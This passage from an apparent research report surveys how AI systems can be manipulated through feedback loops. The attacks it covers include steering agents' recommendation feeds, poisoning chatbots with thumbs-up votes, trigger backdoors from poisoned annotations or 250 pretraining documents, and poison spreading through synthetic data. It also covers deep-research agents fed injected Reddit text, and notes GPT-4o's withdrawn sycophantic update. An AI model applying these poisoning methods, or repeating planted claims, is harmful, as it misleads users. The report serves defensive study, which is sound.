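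Xing and colleagues derived a limit on how far this can go. Let b be the similarity to the profile of an ordinary post that only just qualifies for recommendation, and a the similarity of the attacker's last group. If all the recent likes went to that group and its posts are nearly alike, the bracket in the formula is close to 2, and each of its posts scores about 2a. The ordinary post resembles the attacker's posts only in what both share with the profile, so its average similarity to the recent likes is about ab and its score is b(1 + ab). The attacker's posts keep their place if 2a is at least b(1 + ab), which rearranges to:

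a ≥ b/(2 − b²)

When b is 0.8, a can be as low as 0.59, so the feed can keep recommending posts that are a much worse match for the user than ordinary posts it leaves out.

The chain also has to reach that point. The first group must score above b with no help from earlier likes, the posts within each group must be close to one another, and neighbouring groups must be similar enough for likes to carry over. If aₙ is the similarity of group n to the profile, the last requirement is:

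similarity between groups n and n + 1 ≥ b(1 + b·aₙ)/aₙ₊₁ − 1

In one of the paper's examples, similarity to the profile falls from 0.87 to 0.68 across five groups, with b at 0.8. By this formula, a direct jump from the first group to the last would require a similarity above 0.99 between them. But two posts with those similarities to the profile can have a similarity to each other of at most about 0.95, so the direct jump doesn't meet the condition. With the three groups in between, the required similarity for each step starts at about 0.65 and rises to 0.86 for the last.

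These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also assume that the agent prefers the attacker's posts to borderline ordinary ones and sees every post that qualifies.

The simulation relaxed both assumptions. Xing and colleagues ran it for 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 from the attacker in five groups of 40. In each of 400 rounds, the platform selected the 100 posts with the highest scores and showed the agent ten of them, chosen at random. Once the agent liked a post, the platform could no longer select it. The attacker added nothing after the start. The table gives averages per user.

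| Model running the agent | First round in which the last group filled half the feed | Attacker's posts selected despite too low a similarity to the profile | Of these, posts the agent liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 188 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 |

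The groups appeared in the feed roughly in the planned order. Most of the models liked the attacker's posts more often than ordinary ones. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek V4 Pro liked both at about the same rate, but the attack still worked on them. It can work without the agent favouring the attacker's posts, because a few likes are enough to change how the formula scores posts.

The chain mattered less than the theory suggests. When the attacker used only the last group, its posts still reached 40 of the 50 users. Xing and colleagues explain that they had adapted the attacker's posts from ordinary ones, so likes for the originals also raised the scores of the adapted posts. With more groups, the attacker's posts reached all 50 users.

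Changes to the feedback loop affected the results as expected. The later groups appeared sooner when the formula gave recent likes more weight. They appeared slightly later when it counted the last 10 or 20 likes instead of five, because older likes still counted in favour of the earlier groups. An agent was easier to steer when it had a list of its recent likes and was told to prefer similar posts. Telling it to prefer variety delayed the attack and greatly reduced the number of the attacker's posts that got in.

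Xing and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant. They restarted its session in every round so that it kept no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's posts still took up a large share of the feed, because the platform's record of likes was enough to keep the loop going.

This is a closed-loop test with an attacker who acts once and then stops, which Wei and Zhang's image experiments did not include, though here the attacker's posts stayed on the platform. The simulated platform was far easier to influence than a real one, because the attacker's posts made up about an eleventh of everything on it, and the attacker knew the user's profile and had tailored all 200 posts to it. Xing and colleagues left out other users, popularity and the age of posts, any of which might weaken or strengthen the loop. They point out that other kinds of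 recommendation system work differently and have different weaknesses. They measured what the agents saw and liked, but not whether the steered feed led an agent to do anything harmful.

### The Romanian presidential election of 2024

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Polls had missed his support, and Європейська правда's *ЄС відзначив співпрацю TikTok у розслідуванні втручання у вибори у Румунії* (2026) reports a common belief that a TikTok campaign produced it. The Constitutional Court at first declared the round valid, but on 6 December, two days before the run-off, it annulled the result and ordered the whole election to start again. According to 24 часа's *Пращат на съд румънския бизнесмен, финансирал кампанията на Джорджеску в Tik Tok*, the court cited information about foreign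 interference, specifically by Russia, which Moscow denied. Georgescu could not stand in the new election in May 2025 because the electoral bureau had rejected his candidacy.

There is considerable evidence of coordination. Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover* reports that, shortly after the first round, the Romanian authorities sent the European Commission classified documents alleging that bots had amplified massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok. TikTok later disclosed a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates that attempt to December 2024, after the first round, so the network can't explain how Georgescu came first unless it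 was already active in November.

Prosecutors have also described a paid campaign, and in October 2026 they indicted Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman known on TikTok as "bogpr", for bribing voters. Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou”* (2026) reports from the case file that he offered money and methods for bringing livestreams promoting Georgescu to the top of TikTok's rankings. In messages quoted in Adevărul's *„Vreau să câștige țara”*, he told an acquaintance that he had spent much of the day liking and commenting on posts about Georgescu, and that his feed now showed nothing else. His likes had evidently changed his own feed, but the messages don't show whether they affected other users' feeds.

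Accounts conflict over who paid and for what. Georgescu declared zero campaign spending. According to Marica's *Romanian prosecutors indict alleged financier of Călin Georgescu’s TikTok campaign*, the charges against Peșchir cover $290,225 between 13 October and 27 November 2024, most of it in 868 virtual gifts to 105 TikTok users. Adevărul reports that the indictment also gives a wider figure of almost $958,000 to 265 voters over ten months, and that TikTok confirmed payments of $381,000 from his account to accounts involved in the promotion. Peșchir maintains that his gifts did not depend on how anyone voted. One influencer, who prosecutors say received more than $30,000 in benefits, testified that the gifts were not for political support. A bribery case against a Romanian businessman also leaves open whether Russia financed any part of the campaign.

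None of this shows how much the ranker amplified the campaign. To find out, an investigator would need TikTok's records of how widely it showed the videos before and after the false engagement, and an estimate of how widely it would have shown them without that engagement. Public view counts aren't enough, because real supporters also watched and shared the videos, and successful manipulation would also have produced genuine views.

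On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on platforms' duties. Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists the subjects as political advertising and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts might manipulate the recommender system. The Commission had already ordered TikTok to retain data, and it can request access to the company's algorithms. In February 2026 a spokesman called TikTok "extremely cooperative".

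The case was still open on 8 October 2026, almost two years later. Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România* reports that the Commission was still requesting information from TikTok and was now also using evidence from other European elections. A fine could reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, but the law sets no deadline for a decision. The November findings on the For You feed belong to a separate case about users' mental health and don't cover whether anyone manipulated the election.

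The effect on votes is even harder to establish. A candidate who does much better than his polls may have benefited from a manipulated feed, but the polls may also have missed support he already had. We can't infer from the annulment how many votes the campaign changed. In the bribery case, prosecutors say some TikTok users came to believe they would receive gifts if they voted for Georgescu. If that belief changed their votes, it did so without needing a feedback loop in the ranker.

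## Hostile ratings in the training of language models

ChatGPT users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses these ratings to train its models. A rating can therefore change what the model writes for everyone after the next update, whereas a vote on a video changes who sees that video.

### From a rating to a changed model

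OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals that determine which responses training makes more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, as well as whether users like it. A thumbs-up is therefore one influence among several, and its effect depends on how heavily the developer weights it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a separate reward model to imitate people's ratings, then uses it to score the language model's answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the rated answers. One of them, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works on single votes. In the form that *LLM Hypnosis* uses, training on an answer with a thumbs-up minimises:

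loss = 1 − σ(β·(r − z))

Here r is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since tuning began, and z measures how far the model's answers have drifted overall. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how sharply the loss responds. For a thumbs-down, the expression inside σ changes sign.

If we ignore z, an answer whose probability hasn't changed has a loss of 0.5. If the answer becomes ten times more likely, r is about 2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. The slope of the loss is still about 99 per cent as steep as it was at the start, so training on the vote keeps raising the answer's probability.

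### Where the loop could close

Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot the same question 1,000 times before each update and gives a thumbs-up whenever a certain false answer appears. If the model gives that answer 5 per cent of the time, the attacker can reward it 50 times. If those votes raise the rate to 20 per cent, the attacker can reward it 200 times before the next update. The more often the model gives the false answer, the more often the attacker can reward it without asking more questions.

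An attacker who can get the model to give the false answer gains much less from later rounds. If the answer appears half the time from the start, those rounds can at most double the number of chances to reward it.

Honest users matter more, because they also see the false answer in ordinary conversations and rate it. By Wei and Zhang's equation, the gain from their votes is below 1 if they recognise the answer as false and mark it down, and exactly 1 if they like it as much as the true answer. The false answer becomes more common without further help from the attacker only if honest users prefer it to the alternatives.

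### Planting a claim with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* tests one part of the loop, from votes to a changed model. The attacker has an ordinary account and chooses only the prompts and the ratings, since the model writes every answer. Ratings can make a false claim more frequent only if the model already makes it sometimes but not always. The attacker therefore prompts the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and rewards the false one.

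Models often followed such instructions. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43 per cent of its answers, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, did so in 47 per cent. Zephyr-7B, the main model in the study, gave it in 68 per cent.

The researchers then tuned Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated examples, of which 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest came from a public set of ordinary preferences. One target was an invented African animal called a wag. Before tuning, the model chose a statement that treated the wag as real over one that didn't 5 per cent of the time. After tuning, it did so 51 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent if the attacker had added the ordinary question about wags to the end of each poisoned prompt. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who relied on such a test would not have noticed the problem.

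A model that guesses between two statements picks the false one half the time. The 51 per cent result therefore means that the votes removed the model's preference for the truth but gave it little preference for the falsehood. The 65 per cent result shows some preference for the falsehood.

False financial news gave a stronger result. The model chose the planted headlines 34 per cent of the time before the attack and 81 per cent after it. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still chose them 73 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, because honest ratings on other subjects do little to cancel votes that all push one way. If that holds for large models, millions of honest users would protect a chatbot less than one might expect.

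They also rewarded code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. The tuned model preferred the insecure version in 53 per cent of two-way choices, which is close to chance, but wrote it in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended coding requests. This is the study's most useful result for an attacker, because the insecure code was as short as the secure version and did the same job. Users who only check that the program runs would probably rate the two alike, so the gain from honest votes would be near 1.

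### Why the effect may be smaller in practice

The model mostly did not repeat the false facts when asked open questions, the kind people usually ask chatbots. With up to 5,000 training examples and up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about wags and the economy. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 per cent of its answers contained false content. An attacker hiding among ordinary users is unlikely to supply half of all ratings.

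The researchers put false answers to the ordinary question straight into the training data, which an outside user can't do. At 10 per cent poisoning, the model gave the false claim in 93 per cent of open answers. Tuning can evidently teach a small model a new "fact". The difficult step for an ordinary user is getting votes on contrived prompts to affect the model's answers to normal questions. The researchers suggest that insecure code carried over better because the model already knew how to write it and only had to be trained to do so more often.

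Training settings may also explain some of the gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended results. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used one-fifth the learning rate (which controls the size of each training adjustment) and three passes over the data instead of one.

The attack was also much weaker under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a tuning method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *LLM Hypnosis* calls the effects comparable to those under KTO, but reports 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open ones. The paper does not make clear whether the 11 per cent is the final rate or a rise over the untuned model. Either way, it is far below 51 or 65 per cent, so the attack's strength appears to depend heavily on the tuning method.

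The researchers simulated the pipeline on models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They included GPT-5 only in the check that models would choose at random. They assigned the ratings themselves when they built the data set, rather than collecting votes from a live chat. They point out that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine. They also trained each model only once, so the study tested a single link in the feedback loop.

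### Attackers with more access

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who works as an annotator, one of the people a developer recruits to write prompts and choose the better of two answers. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to them, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. Anyone who knows the word could then get harmful answers from a model that otherwise refuses.

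When the attacker controlled only 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 conversations, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from about 75 to 44 per cent on prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor reached the final language model only when the attacker controlled about 5 per cent, or some 2,100 conversations. Rando and Tramèr attribute this to the attacker's lack of direct control over the last stage, in which the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. They say that corrupting 5 per cent of the data may be impractical, and even that figure rests on the assumptions that there are no quality checks and that both stages of training use the same prompts.

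They also found that running the last stage twice on data with 3 per cent poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than running it once with 5 per cent, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in the first case. They suggest that the share of poisoned data therefore matters more than the number of poisoned examples, the opposite of the conclusion in *LLM Hypnosis*. Both findings can be right, since the tuning methods differ and repeating old examples isn't the same as adding new ones. If a developer has a million ratings, an attacker who needs 5 per cent of them must supply 50,000, while one who needs a few hundred could supply them alone.

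A backdoor of this kind doesn't form a loop by itself, because ordinary users never type the trigger and so never see or rate the harmful answers. Like the fault in the corrupted malware detector, the backdoor persists because nobody has removed it.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, studied code assistants, which suggest code while a programmer types. Their attacker needs only ordinary accounts that agree to share data. Some assistants learn from users' corrections to their suggestions, so besides voting, the attacker can write part of the training data by "correcting" good code into bad.

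Sun and colleagues tested an attack on an assistant that learns from users' corrections without retraining. It stores the corrections and shows the most relevant ones to the language model as examples when someone asks a similar question. The researchers rebuilt a published system of this type on GPT-3.5 and submitted 94 malicious corrections, of which it accepted 88. Between 0.6 and 8.8 per cent of later test questions then produced the output the attacker wanted, depending on the attacker's goal and how the system searched its examples.

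In another experiment, researchers retrained a small code model on five successive batches of data. The attacker planted suggestions, including an outdated security protocol, an advertisement and a malicious library with a misspelt name, to appear in response to triggers that ordinary programmers write, such as a line that loads a popular library. When the attacker poisoned 0.01 per cent of the last batch, the planted suggestion appeared in 21 to 69 per cent of tests that contained the trigger.

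Sun and colleagues also tested how long the effect would last by poisoning only the first batch. Each table cell gives the success rate after the poisoned update, followed by the rate after four clean updates.

| Planted suggestion | 0.01% of first batch poisoned | 0.1% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated security protocol | 79.0%, then 0.0% | 98.7%, then 2.9% | 99.9%, then 95.8% |
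| Advertisement | 21.5%, then 0.0% | 90.8%, then 0.3% | 100.0%, then 31.0% |
| Malicious library | 32.0%, then 0.0% | 98.9%, then 0.1% | 99.7%, then 91.8% |

At the two lower rates the poison faded almost completely, as an old push does when the gain is below 1. When the attacker also poisoned the fifth batch, all three suggestions came back. At 1 per cent, two of the three suggestions barely faded. The training method replayed some earlier examples to stop the model forgetting old skills, which may also have helped the poison survive.

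This is a rare experiment that follows an attack through several updates, but it doesn't test a closed loop. The later batches were ordinary open-source code that the researchers had divided up in advance, and they included none of the model's own suggestions. In a real assistant, programmers who accepted a bad suggestion would send it back as approved code. The table shows how fast the poison fades without this feedback, so it might last longer in real use.

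### Telling hostile votes from honest ones

Sun and colleagues tested three existing filters on data with 1 per cent poisoning, which should be the easiest level to spot. The most sensitive filter caught at most 55 per cent of the inserted material, and only about one in a thousand of the items it flagged was malicious. It would also have discarded 46 per cent of a completely clean dataset. Another filter discarded only 2.2 per cent of clean data but caught about the same share of the malicious samples, which is little better than deleting at random.

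The filters look for unusual examples, but a careful attacker submits ordinary-looking ones. Sun and colleagues suggest judging the accounts instead, for instance by trusting verified users more. They estimate, though, that about ten accounts would be enough to reach 0.01 per cent in a system with 100,000 users who share data. An attacker can also buy accounts that already have an honest history.

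A hostile vote can also look the same as an honest one. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined the praise and complaints that people write in real conversations with chatbots. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users praise a model for granting a request it should have refused. These users got what they wanted, so their praise is sincere. A filter that removed insincere votes would keep it, although training on it could make the model less safe.

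Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort users' messages into praise, complaint and neither, and it was right only 55 per cent of the time on full conversations. Training a model on what the complaints asked for helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. With feedback this noisy, a developer would struggle to tell a small hostile campaign from ordinary disagreement among users.

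### Whether Tay learned from its users

People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, as the case where such an attack succeeded. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft shut it down, deleted as many as 96,000 tweets, and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016).

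Microsoft did intend Tay to learn, and its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. But some of the worst tweets may have involved no learning, because Tay had a built-in feature that made it repeat whatever a user told it to. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* describes this feature and a post on the forum 4chan urging people to flood the bot with abuse.

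The Hacker News reports that Tay also gave offensive replies without such a request. These replies fit the idea that Tay had learned from its attackers, but they could also have come from its original training data or the current conversation. PCWorld noted that Microsoft hadn't explained how the attack worked, although many people believed that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. Settling the question would require knowing whether Microsoft updated the model during those hours, and whether users uninvolved in the attack then received the attackers' phrases.

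Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, treat Tay as an example of dialogue-based learning, in which a developer regularly retrains a chatbot on its recent conversations. They say that the incident revealed little technical detail. In the form they describe, the chatbot trains only on what users wrote, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes. An abusive reply could still affect the next round of training indirectly, by provoking users to write abuse that is then included in the training data.

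Tay collected no thumbs-up votes in any of these accounts. If it did learn from its attackers, it learned from their words, so it is at best weak evidence about ratings.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and found that it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, nobody attacked the system, and the ratings came from ordinary users.

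The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's unclear from this episode how much of the increase in sycophancy came from user ratings.

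The episode suggests that ratings can help change a chatbot that had 500 million weekly users at the time. No simulation on a 7-billion-parameter model can establish that. The episode also fits the condition for growth without an attacker, since users preferred the worse answers. But the loop doesn't seem to have completed a round. OpenAI restored the older version within days, and its account doesn't mention training another model on ratings of the sycophantic one.

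Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI first gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. A preference for flattery had helped to train the model and then helped it to pass testing. Checking a model trained with user ratings requires some other kind of evidence. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy directly and block a release over such problems even when user tests look good.

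An attacker trying to repeat the episode on purpose would want to know how many votes OpenAI uses, how much weight it gives them, and whether it looks for accounts that vote together. OpenAI's two statements don't include those details. Keeping them secret makes an attack harder to plan, but it also prevents outside researchers from working out whether a few hundred votes could affect ChatGPT the way they affected Zephyr-7B.

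## False content that returns through training data and search

An attacker can influence a language model's answers without rating any of them, because models also learn from what people publish. Suppose the charger's seller claims on several forums that the charger passed an independent safety test, which never took place. A developer may then train a new model on those posts, along with billions of other pages. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the posts while answering a question about chargers. This route is faster because nobody has to train a model first.

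If the chatbot repeats the claim, a blogger may copy its answer into a review. The next system finds both the posts and the review, and the review looks like independent confirmation. This would complete a malicious feedback loop, but researchers have measured only some of its steps.

| Link | Measured for training data? | Measured for search? |
|---|---|---|
| The false page reaches the system | Partly: auditors found propaganda in a large web archive | Yes, in simulations |
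| The system repeats the falsehood | Yes, when researchers trained an existing model further on poisoned examples; in training from scratch, only for behaviour that a trigger sets off | Yes, in simulations and in audits of chatbots |
| Somebody republishes the answer | No | No |
| The copy strengthens the falsehood in the next system | Only where one model trains directly on another's output | No |

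### What 250 documents can do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began like an ordinary document, then switched to a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

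The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share, as *LLM Hypnosis* did for ratings.

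The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents can change what a model believes. Its trigger appeared nowhere else in the training text, so no other document taught the model to do anything different after it. When a false claim is about a well-known subject, the model also learns from accurate pages. If 250 pages say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, many thousands of others say or imply that it is Canberra. Learning to produce gibberish is also much simpler than learning a false belief that holds up across differently worded questions.

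As with Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, ordinary users never see the triggered behaviour, so this attack doesn't form a loop by itself. Further training may even gradually remove the behaviour. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Both experiments test only a single link of the loop, since no model's output went into another model's training.

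250 pages might be enough to plant a belief about a subject that hardly anyone has written about. If only 50 genuine pages mention a minor official or an obscure laboratory, the attacker's pages would outnumber them five to one. Souly and colleagues didn't test this case, but it would matter most to someone spreading propaganda.

### Poison that passes from model to model

Developers now train many models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. This shortens the loop, because a falsehood can pass from one model to the next without anyone publishing it on the web.

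Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how easily this happens. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on a few thousand examples, 2 per cent of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples planted a claim, such as a wrong value for a mathematical constant or praise for one technology company, and others planted a backdoor. They then asked the model ordinary questions and counted how many of its answers contained the planted material.

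The poisoned models often behaved as the attacker wanted when asked about the right subject, but planted material appeared in at most 1.1 per cent of the synthetic answers, and usually in far fewer. Liang and colleagues explain that a model repeats a false value for a constant only when somebody asks about that constant. In the question sets they examined, fewer than one question in 400 concerned any of the planted subjects. Since 2 per cent of the training examples were poisoned and at most 1.1 per cent of the answers were, the loop gain for this kind of poison was at most about 0.55, and in most cases below 0.25.

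They then designed an attack that could spread by hiding the planted material inside ordinary answers on other subjects, so the model learns to insert it where it doesn't belong. In most versions of the attack, between 14 and 88 per cent of the synthetic answers contained the material, starting from the same 2 per cent. One version failed, with rates of 0.16 to 1.3 per cent, so the result depends on details an attacker could easily get wrong.

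Liang and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test over five generations, in which each model trained on answers from the one before. The attacker poisoned only the first generation. Ordinary poison became much less effective after that generation, while the modified attack remained as effective or grew stronger. This is direct evidence that poisoning can persist through synthetic data after the attacker has stopped.

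The conditions favoured the attacker, however, because the questions that produced the synthetic data came from the same collections as the poisoned training examples. A real developer might use quite different questions. The modified attack also spreads only if the inserted content is common, which makes it hard to hide. If half of all synthetic answers contain an irrelevant remark about a technology company, a developer who reads ten at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If 14 per cent contain one, the chance is still 78 per cent. Liang and colleagues found ways to insert the material more smoothly, which let most of it past an automatic detector, but they didn't test whether a person would notice it.

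### Model collapse and accumulated data

Repeated training on synthetic data can also damage a model even without an attack. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each later model on text that its predecessor had written. The models got worse from one generation to the next. Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output, so rare material disappears first, and over time the output becomes narrower and less accurate. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

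Most rare poison should disappear in the same way. Suppose a false claim appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model reproduces the mix of documents it trained on, apart from sampling luck. The loop gain then averages 1, but the claim's share drifts up or down each round, and if it reaches zero it stays there. In this simplified case, the claim has a 99.9 per cent chance of eventually disappearing and a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over completely. An equally rare true claim has the same chances, so collapse can also remove the information that would have corrected a falsehood.

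Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data whenever they collect more. They compared replacing the data in every round with adding each round's synthetic data to a growing pool that still contains the original real data. For linear regression they could calculate the result exactly. If the data are replaced, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool and adds 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total can't exceed:

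1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. After ten rounds, the error is therefore ten times its original size with replacement but only about 1.55 times with accumulation. Experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules also found that accumulation prevented the collapse.

Neither team included an attacker, but their results suggest that keeping all the old data involves a trade-off. The attacker's documents stay in the pool too, and every later model trains on them again. Their share falls as the pool grows, but this gives little protection against the kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested if the number of malicious documents stays the same. Accumulation does help against a false claim about a well-covered subject, because the honest pages that contradict it also stay in the pool. As in Wei and Zhang's model, real data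 can keep a system close to its source without making it safe from manipulation.

### Changing what an AI search tool finds

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with references. Running many searches doesn't necessarily protect it from a single bad page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that such agents often return to the same few forum threads and videos, however people word the question. In one system, the same product-comparison video turned up for 11 different questions. Anyone can post a comment on pages like these, so an attacker can change what the agent reads without building a website or controlling the search engine.

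The researchers tested three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented business or product to the short extract from one frequently returned page. The agent saw the added words only when a search returned that page. The researchers posted nothing on the live web.

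| System | Runs in which search returned the altered page | Reports naming the invented product, as a share of all runs | The same, as a share of runs that returned the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rates in the last column, but the lower rates in the column before it better describe what an attacker could expect. The rates also varied with the subject. When search returned the altered page, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0 to 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be less likely to accept claims about unknown cryptocurrencies.

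The extracts were about 25 words long, so 13 added words made up a third of what the agent read from that page. In a harder test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. This text was at most 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, yet 18 to 31 per cent of all reports named the invented product.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test such text on OpenAI's or Google's systems, because that would have meant publishing false content on the live web. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* nevertheless described the research as showing that it can manipulate the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers only counted the sources that the two companies' research agents cited for the same questions. Pages with user-posted content made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from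 Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI Deep Research. If citations reflect what the agents read, Google's agent is much more exposed to this attack than OpenAI's, but an agent can also read a page without citing it.

Companies already seem to be trying similar methods. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up their content. In response, Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports. The rate was lower mostly because search returned an altered page in only about a fifth of runs.

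We don't know how long the effect of such a comment would last. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure this, and they note that moderators may delete the comment or a search engine may stop returning the page. An attacker whose comments disappear after a week has to keep posting them, unless other people have repeated the claim by then.

The study tested only one link of the loop, since no report went back onto the web for a later search to find. But its figures help show what a full loop would require. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent like Co-STORM about restaurants in a city, and 310 of them get a report recommending the invented one. If one in 310 of these readers repeats the recommendation on a page that searches return just as often, the altered page leads to one new page. At any lower rate, the claim dies out once moderators remove the original. If one in 100 repeats it, the altered page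 leads to 3.1 new ones, and the claim spreads. Nobody has measured how often readers republish such answers, and people who visit the address and find no restaurant would lower the rate.

Growth would also slow as copies accumulated. When the researchers altered three pages instead of one, the share of all reports naming the invented product rose by only 9 to 11 percentage points. In STORM and OmniThink, this was mostly because search was more likely to return at least one altered page. Among runs where search did return an altered page, the share rose by only about 4 points in those two systems. It rose by 11 points in Co-STORM, which accounted for most of that system's overall rise. These increases may mean that agents trust a claim more when several pages agree. The loop would depend on this kind of false confirmation, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

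### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. A report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 domains and cited an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a copy in the AI Incident Database. Few people seem to read the sites. One gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by researchers from the American Sunlight Project, argues that the intended readers may be AI systems and calls the practice "LLM grooming".

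Two audits in spring 2025 tested whether a Moscow-based network was succeeding in grooming chatbots to repeat its false claims. NewsGuard's audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that leading chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate and little evidence of grooming.

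| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
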